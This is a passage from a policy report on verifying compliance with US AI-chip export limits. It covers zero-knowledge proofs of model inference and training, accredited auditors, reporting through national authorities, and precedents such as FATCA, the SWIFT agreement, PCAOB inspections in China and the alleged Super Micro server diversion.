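A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Unlike a workload certificate, it does not depend on the chip maker's honesty. The amount of computation required varies enormously with the statement being proved.

The TPP limit is among the easiest to prove. The operator first publishes a "commitment" to each relevant tenant's TPP, which hides the number but prevents the operator from changing it later. With suitable commitments, anyone can combine them into a commitment to their total. The operator then proves that 12,000,000 minus the total is not negative. Cryptographers call this a range proof, and established versions fit into less than a kilobyte and take a fraction of a second. BIS would learn only that the committed numbers add up to no more than the limit. An auditor would still have to check the numbers against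 the operator's records, because the proof does not show that they are true.

#### Proofs about AI models

Proving that a particular model produced a particular answer takes far more work. The prover commits to the model's weights, converts each step of the computation into equations, calculates every intermediate value and answers random challenges about them. The intermediate values take up a lot of memory. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights requires about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fits on one 80-gigabyte chip only because the software processes one layer at a time.

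The computation needed to prove inference has fallen quickly. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a reply of a 32-billion-parameter model over 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) in 92.5 seconds on one chip. The largest model handled so far, by Anthropic's FlashProve, has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic suggests in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

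The table gives measured results for five systems. The figures for zkLLM and VeriLoRA come from Xia and colleagues. The overhead of FlashProve comes from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and the result for zkLLMPoT comes from *zkLLMPoT* by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026). The researchers used different hardware and security levels, so the results are only roughly comparable.

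| System | What it proves | Largest model | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass of a text through a committed model | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| Sable | A whole reply | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the original computation |
| FlashProve | By default, the next token after a text of 1,024 tokens | 400.7 billion | 70 to 95 times the original computation |
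| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the original step |
| zkLLMPoT | A model's score on an auditor's test | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations covered |

Sable's proofs reveal a little about the model, so it is not a zero-knowledge system. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model's weights, and therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights. Sable also requires the provider to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and this version's first choice of the next token matches the original's just 86.3 per cent of the time.

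#### Proving a sample

BIS might license the software company to run one named model on its 800 chips but not to train any. At Sable's overhead, proving every answer would take another 33,000 to 40,000 chips. Instead, the company could fingerprint its list of requests and answers, let an auditor choose 300 at random, and prove only those. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so 300 would cost about $19 and occupy one chip for less than eight hours. If the company had used a different model for 1 per cent of the listed requests, the sample would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the substitution, but would not detect requests missing from the list.

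Other researchers check a sample of the computation behind a single answer. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs of randomly chosen layers in models of up to 70 billion parameters, though the largest test was run only once. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to all the intermediate values of a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. In exchange, it detects cheating only with some probability and reveals some of the model's weights and intermediate values to the checker.

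#### Proofs about training

Training is much harder to prove than inference. The thousandfold overhead in the table is for low-rank fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of a model. For full training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues of about 500,000 times. Ansari also rates proof of training as requiring research and development.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can avoid most of that overhead. In their design, the trainer fingerprints intermediate values during training and later proves only a random sample of the steps. A device on the network independently records the traffic between servers, since a trainer could otherwise invent consistent records of a computation that never happened. The trainer could also commit in advance to a limit, such as a maximum amount of computing, and prove during the run that it was staying within it.

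They estimate that the system adds 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. This figure leaves out the cost of generating the proofs, so it can't be compared directly with the estimate of 500,000 times. The system is still a blueprint, with 13 open problems and a prototype about 36 months away. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their weights at a time. Developers of the most advanced models rely on both.

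Liang and colleagues' method tests the finished model and does not examine the training run. The developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the model's score without revealing its weights. This could support a claim that a model meets a required standard. It would be weak evidence of compliance with a licence that forbade dangerous abilities, because a developer could submit a harmless model and conceal another trained on the same chips.

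### What still leaves the country

The Frankfurt operator could combine the cheaper methods. A local attestation check would confirm that it had 2,000 working chips, and an auditor would check that the log accounted for all their hours. The operator would then calculate its threshold answer from the log. Hiding 50 of the software company's chips would require false log entries that matched the invoices and power readings.

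The table shows what each method would send abroad if a trusted party inside the country did the detailed checks. The last row covers work or chips that the operator has not declared.

| Report item | Local attestation | Threshold answer | Local log with fingerprint | Workload certificate | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity and count | Pass or fail only | No | No | Only if the statement includes it | No |
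| Location | The approved site's name | The names of the sites covered | No | The site's name, if needed | Only if part of the statement |
| Customer identity and ownership | No | No | No | No | No |
| Compute used by each customer | No | Whether the combined total is over the limit | No | Only if the statement includes it | Whether the figure is within the limit |
| Records of what was run | No | No | Fingerprint only | Pass or fail, or the program's fingerprint | Only the statement proved |
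| Can it show that nothing is unreported? | No | No | No, but totals can reveal gaps on known chips | In principle, on known chips only | No, it covers only the committed data |

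## Sending reports through a national authority or an auditor

A threshold answer or a local attestation check is only as reliable as the records behind it, so someone both sides trust has to inspect those records. That could be an authority in the importing country, an accredited auditor, or US officials visiting with the host government's consent. None of these arrangements requires sending the records to Washington, but under each one BIS would have to accept less than it could demand directly.

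### The importing country's own authority

The Frankfurt operator could file its full report with a German agency, most naturally the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), which already licenses German exports. BAFA would check and keep the report, then send BIS only the part that the two governments had agreed on. For example, BAFA might state that 2,000 chips are at the site and that companies from the listed places never received more than 12 million TPP. If BIS doubted the statement, it would ask BAFA, not the operator.

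The EU, Indian and Saudi data laws all make it easier to report to the home government than to a foreign one, but each home government would still have to make reporting mandatory.

The agency would also need a legal basis for passing information to BIS. A binding agreement between the governments could provide one. It could also serve as the international agreement that the GDPR and the EU's Data Act call for when a foreign authority demands data, which would remove the need to decide whether US courts review BIS's decisions closely enough.

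BIS would have to rely on an agency with its own priorities. A government competing for data centres may be slow to report that one has lost chips. Some customers may also trust their own authorities less than they trust BIS, and a foreign company renting chips in Riyadh might not want any government to hold a complete record of its use.

### Visits by US officials

BIS already sends export control officers to inspect goods abroad. In a post-shipment verification, an officer visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as agreed. The officer can read records on site without copying them, though Saudi law may treat even that as disclosure. The visit requires the host government's consent, because one state's officials have no right to inspect premises in another without it.

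Such visits are rare. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment verifications for about 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong from fiscal year 2020 to 2024. That is roughly one for every 14,600 exports, though the exports include goods of every kind. BIS had left 99 of the 642 cases open, including 23 in which nobody had made the visit, and senior officials learned of the backlog from the auditors.

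If the officer cannot complete a check, for instance because the buyer restricts access, a BIS compliance specialist rates the check "unverified" and submits the rating to a supervisor. The specialist should then put the company on an internal watch list or refer the case to investigators. Under a policy that BIS announced in October 2022, if a company's government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can add the company to its public Unverified List, and after another 60 days to the Entity List. The inspector general reported 62 verifications in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2022 and 238 the year after. The policy and the end of China's pandemic restrictions probably both contributed to that rise.

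### Accredited export auditors

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, has proposed that private auditors do most of this work. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* notes that BIS has a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Under the proposal, the importer would hire and pay an audit firm. BIS would accredit the firm, approve its audit plan and penalize it if it failed to carry out the plan. Candidates include the large accounting firms and inspection companies such as SGS and TÜV.

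The auditor would visit data centres at random, compare the number of servers with the number expected, and examine a few closely. It would report to BIS if it found evidence of a violation. Otherwise, BIS might need to learn little more than that the audit had taken place.

Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or $2.50 a chip. That is roughly $3,000 per visit, which seems low for travel, an inspection of a secure building and a written report, although the proposal calls the estimate an upper bound. If auditors allocated visits strictly by number of chips, an operator with 2,000 chips would be inspected about once every seven months. Even at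 several times the estimated price, inspecting that operator would cost very little compared with the $60 million it might cost to replace its chips.

BIS could require audits as a licence condition, or waive the licence for buyers that hire an auditor. Either option would work for the operator in Riyadh, but neither would apply to the Frankfurt operator's ordinary purchases, which need no licence. BIS could require an audit in Frankfurt if that operator applied for a licence to keep serving the software company.

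No accreditation system exists yet, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge. If an operator hired an inspection firm today, BIS would have no duty to accept the firm's findings. IAPS estimates, with high uncertainty, that three BIS employees could start an accreditation system in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it.

#### What BIS would receive

An auditor protects the operator's records only if the rules keep them out of the auditor's report. In Avellar and Grunewald's version of an on-site inspection, the company submits its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and its shipping logs to the auditor or through a BIS website. The auditor photographs the equipment and the inventory records and uploads the pictures to a BIS database. The final report lists the serial numbers checked and any discrepancies. BIS would therefore receive nearly as much information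 about the chips as from a direct report, and it would also have pictures of the building.

The proposed audit of customer checks would disclose more. The standard report would name the customer and its beneficial owners and describe how the customer intends to use the chips. If those owners were individuals, an auditor in Frankfurt would need the same grounds as the operator to send their names to BIS.

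A narrower report could give the site, the date, the sample size and one of three findings: "consistent", "inconsistent" or "unable to check". The auditor would keep the working papers in Germany for an agreed period, and BIS could request specific papers through BAFA if the finding was bad. This is closer to Grunewald's idea of reporting suspected violations. The arrangement would work best with a German company as auditor, since BIS could more easily subpoena an American company's files.

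#### Compute provisioning audits

Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits" of the computing that each customer receives. These would show who uses the servers, which counting them does not. The auditor would see allocation logs, billing records, usage data and sometimes power readings, but would not need to open a customer's program.

The provider would do most of the work, and so would presumably bear most of the cost. It would add up each customer's jobs for the period and check the result against the total chip-hours billed. If it could not measure how busy the chips were, it could assume a standard rate of use. The most important choice for customer confidentiality is whether the reports go to BIS or only to accredited auditors. If they went only to an auditor, BIS could receive a yes or no for each provider.

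The proposal predates the remote-access rule and measures total computation over time, not capacity. An auditor checking the 12 million TPP limit would instead look for the largest number of chips the software company had at any one time. This is simpler because the auditor needs only the allocation logs and doesn't have to estimate utilization.

To catch a tenant that divides its work among several providers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as US banks do to detect fraud. In Europe this would create a new problem, because competing cloud companies would tell each other who their customers are. Each provider could instead report to the same auditor, which would add up the figures and disclose the total only if it exceeded the limit.

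### What the Super Micro case shows about inspections

An inspection can fail even when inspectors get into the building, as the US indictment over servers made by Super Micro describes. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* says that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, many of which went on to China. Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's compliance team, including at an audit in August 2025. They allegedly showed some of the same replicas to US Commerce Department inspectors later that year, after using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers.

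Besides the alleged use of replicas, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) recounts claims that one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and that false leases made it look as if the buyer had enough data centre space for its purchases. Prosecutors also say the defendants got the manufacturer to lift its holds on shipments.

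One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant. Its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

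An auditor could guard against replicas by choosing servers at random, switching them on and requesting signed replies from their chips. But these servers were supposedly in storage, without power or a network connection, so a routine remote check would not have reached them. An auditor should find it suspicious in itself that servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars are sitting idle in a warehouse.

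The "friendly" auditor is a harder problem for the IAPS proposal, because an importer that chooses and pays its auditor will prefer a lenient one. The threat of losing accreditation would help only if BIS discovered the leniency. BIS could instead assign auditors at random from its approved list, or send a second firm to repeat some inspections. Staff interviews and whistleblower protection, which Baker and colleagues recommend for checking treaties on AI, could also help expose this kind of fraud, because any of the people who unload, relabel and repack thousands of dummy servers might reveal it.

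### Tax reports through local authorities

The closest precedent for a report that passes through a national authority is the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), a 2010 US law. It requires banks abroad to report accounts held by Americans to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Banks that refuse face a 30 per cent withholding tax on certain payments from the United States. Many European banks could not report directly to the IRS without breaking their own countries' secrecy or data protection laws.

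The United States therefore negotiated agreements with individual governments. Under the most common type, each bank reports to its own tax authority, as domestic law requires, and that authority sends the data to the IRS once a year. More than 100 governments have accepted some form of agreement. This largely settled the conflict for the banks but moved the legal risk to the tax authorities.

#### The Belgian dispute

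Belgium signed its agreement in 2014. The data sent each year include the account holder's name, address, date of birth, balance and income, according to PPC Land's *CJEU takes on FATCA* (2026). In 2020 a group of "accidental Americans", people who are US nationals by birth but have few other ties to the US, complained to the Belgian Data Protection Authority.

The Belgian Data Protection Authority banned the FATCA transfers in 2023, but a Brussels court annulled that decision for inadequate reasoning. In April 2025 the authority again found the transfers unlawful and gave the Belgian tax administration a year to correct them. The administration appealed, and the court sent 13 questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to the authority's *FATCA* (2025). PPC Land expects a ruling in 2027 or 2028. Courts in France and Luxembourg have upheld similar transfers, so the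 Belgian authority's view may not prevail.

The reasons for the 2025 decision are useful to anyone drafting an agreement on chips. According to Freshfields' *Belgian DPA's new FATCA ruling adds pressure on EU-US data transfers*, the authority accepted that a binding agreement between public bodies could in principle justify such transfers. It objected that the FATCA agreement covered every American, with or without signs of tax evasion, set no date for the IRS to delete the data, and gave people no enforceable right to correct their data. The authority also rejected the GDPR's exception for important public interests, because the transfers were large and happened every year.

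A twice-yearly list of all the operator's customers would raise the same objections if it named individuals. The hospital and the bank have no more connection to chip smuggling than most accidental Americans have to tax evasion. An agreement that covered only company names, and only tenants above a threshold, would avoid most of these objections.

A chip agreement would also lack FATCA's main legal defence. Article 96 of the GDPR preserves international agreements made before 24 May 2016 if they complied with EU law at the time, and the French and Luxembourg courts relied on it in relation to FATCA. A new agreement would have to meet the GDPR's current standards.

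Some governments want to change those standards for tax data, though a change confined to tax authorities would not help a data centre. *Spanien vill luckra upp GDPR* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Spain and other member states are pressing for a more flexible Article 49. An advocate for accidental Americans has asked the European Data Protection Board to confirm that its limits on large, systematic transfers will still apply, according to Law360's *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps*.

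### Bank-transfer data and Europol

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began subpoenaing records from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. SWIFT kept a copy of its European messages in the United States, where the Treasury could subpoena them. After newspapers revealed the programme in 2006, Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken Belgian law by complying. SWIFT then reorganized its storage so that messages sent within Europe stayed there, and the Treasury needed European consent to keep receiving them.

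The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and approved a revised one that July. Under the revised agreement, the Treasury sends each request to SWIFT with a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the request is necessary for fighting terrorism and as narrow as possible. Once Europol approves the request, it is legally binding on SWIFT in the EU.

The agreement also bars the Treasury from searching the data except in terrorism cases and requires it to delete unextracted data within five years. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, can question or block searches.

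Europol's check proved weaker than it looked. In 2011 the body that then supervised Europol's data protection reported that the Treasury's written requests were too abstract and too alike for Europol to verify properly. Europol had approved them all, relying partly on information given orally. It also had an interest in approving them, since European police benefit from leads found in the data. In 2013 the Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended after reports that US intelligence had tapped SWIFT's network outside the agreement. The Commission found no breach, and the agreement remained in force.

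To check BIS's requests, BAFA would need written reasons for each, the power to refuse, and a way to publish how often it refused. A request about one tenant would be easier to check than one for every operator's customer list.

### Chinese audit papers

The third precedent involved a much less friendly government, China's. US law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a US regulator, to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American exchanges, including foreign auditors. China refused for years to let the PCAOB see Chinese auditors' working papers, citing state secrecy and a law against giving securities records to foreign regulators without approval.

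The two sides signed a memorandum on enforcement cooperation in 2013, but the PCAOB complained that China still did not provide timely access. In 2020 the US Congress passed a law banning US trading in a company's shares if the board could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. Roughly 200 Chinese companies could have been affected.

In August 2022 the board signed a protocol with two Chinese regulators. The protocol allowed the board to choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete working papers, keep the information it needed and interview staff. Inspectors could view certain sensitive items, such as personal details, but not copy them. The Chinese regulators helped provide the papers and took part in interviews, which let them present the arrangement as cooperation between governments.

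More than 30 US staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms. In December 2022 the board announced that it had obtained complete access, which stopped the countdown to delisting. The inspections found serious faults in all four of the audits examined at KPMG's mainland firm and in three of the four at PwC's Hong Kong firm. Any editing of the papers beforehand had evidently not hidden these faults. A year later the board announced fines against Chinese firms totalling $7.9 million.

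The view-only rule is worth copying. An inspector in Frankfurt could view the software company's invoices and the allocation log on a screen, compare them, and leave with only the conclusion. The viewing would probably still count as access by a foreign authority under EU law, so the governments would have to authorize it in their agreement.

### What an agreement on chips would have

The table compares the three precedents with the position on chip reports in December 2026.

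| Feature | FATCA | Bank-transfer data | Audit papers | Chip reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic legal basis for the transfer | National laws and agreements with the US | EU-US agreement | Chinese regulators' approval | None made for the purpose |
| Limits on reuse | Mainly tax purposes; no deletion date for the IRS | Terrorism cases only; deletion after five years | View-only access to some items | US confidentiality rules for licence information |
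| Neutral check | None before the transfer | Europol, though its early checks were weak | None | None |
| Penalty for refusal | 30 per cent withholding tax | Enforcement of a binding request | Loss of US stock market listing | Loss of access to chips |

The threat of delisting seems to have mattered most in getting any information shared. It was the main difference between the 2013 and 2022 arrangements on audit papers, which involved the same countries and much the same secrecy laws. BIS can already make a comparable threat, because operators have few good substitutes for American chips.

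Congress specified how many failed inspections would end a Chinese company's listing, whereas a data centre that misses the remote-access deadline faces unspecified "future export restrictions". An agreement could set out steps, such as 30 days to answer a question, then an inspection, then a suspension of new deliveries. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so the inspecting side need not prove what the other was hiding. In a chip agreement, deadlines should be paused while a national authority considers a genuine legal objection.

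A penalty cannot make a transfer lawful in Europe, as the cases of SWIFT and the Belgian tax administration showed. The EU or Germany would have to require the reports by law, and the agreement would have to limit how BIS could use them. The Export Control Reform Act generally keeps licence information from the public but does not stop BIS from using it in another investigation. European customers would want a rule that BIS could use the reports only to enforce chip controls and must delete them by a set date.

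The neutral check is the feature that leaves the most room for new arrangements. An accredited auditor could provide it at the data centre, and BAFA could do so for BIS's requests. The assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42 shows that companies can make private arrangements with both governments' support, but it is secret, so it would be a poor model for customers who want to know what leaves the country. The amended Chip Security Act would at least require Commerce to consider local data laws, which might give it a reason to start such talks.

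### Whether CLOUD Act agreements could cover the reports

The CLOUD Act already lets the United States make agreements with other countries that lift legal barriers to cross-border data requests. Under these agreements, each country's investigators may send orders directly to communications and cloud companies in the other. The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in October 2022, and the one with Australia in January 2024. The EU opened talks in 2019.

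These agreements are for investigating serious crime. An order must target a specific person, account or other identifier, and the UK agreement requires an offence punishable by at least three years in prison. A regular report to BIS is not tied to a suspect and covers customers who have done nothing wrong. Some of its data also falls outside the agreements, which cover users' communications, stored files and account records, not a provider's inventory of its own chips.

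A smuggling case could qualify, because conspiring to violate US export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, according to the Justice Department. If the EU had an agreement and US prosecutors suspected the software company of diverting chips, they might be able to order the Frankfurt operator to produce that company's account records. They could not use the same order to learn what the hospital and the bank rented.

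The two governments could not add a reporting schedule to a CLOUD Act agreement, because the statute defines what these agreements are for. They would need a separate treaty or new legislation. They could still adopt the act's requirement to name a target. BIS would then receive routine totals covering all tenants, but would have to identify a tenant and give its reasons before requesting that tenant's records.
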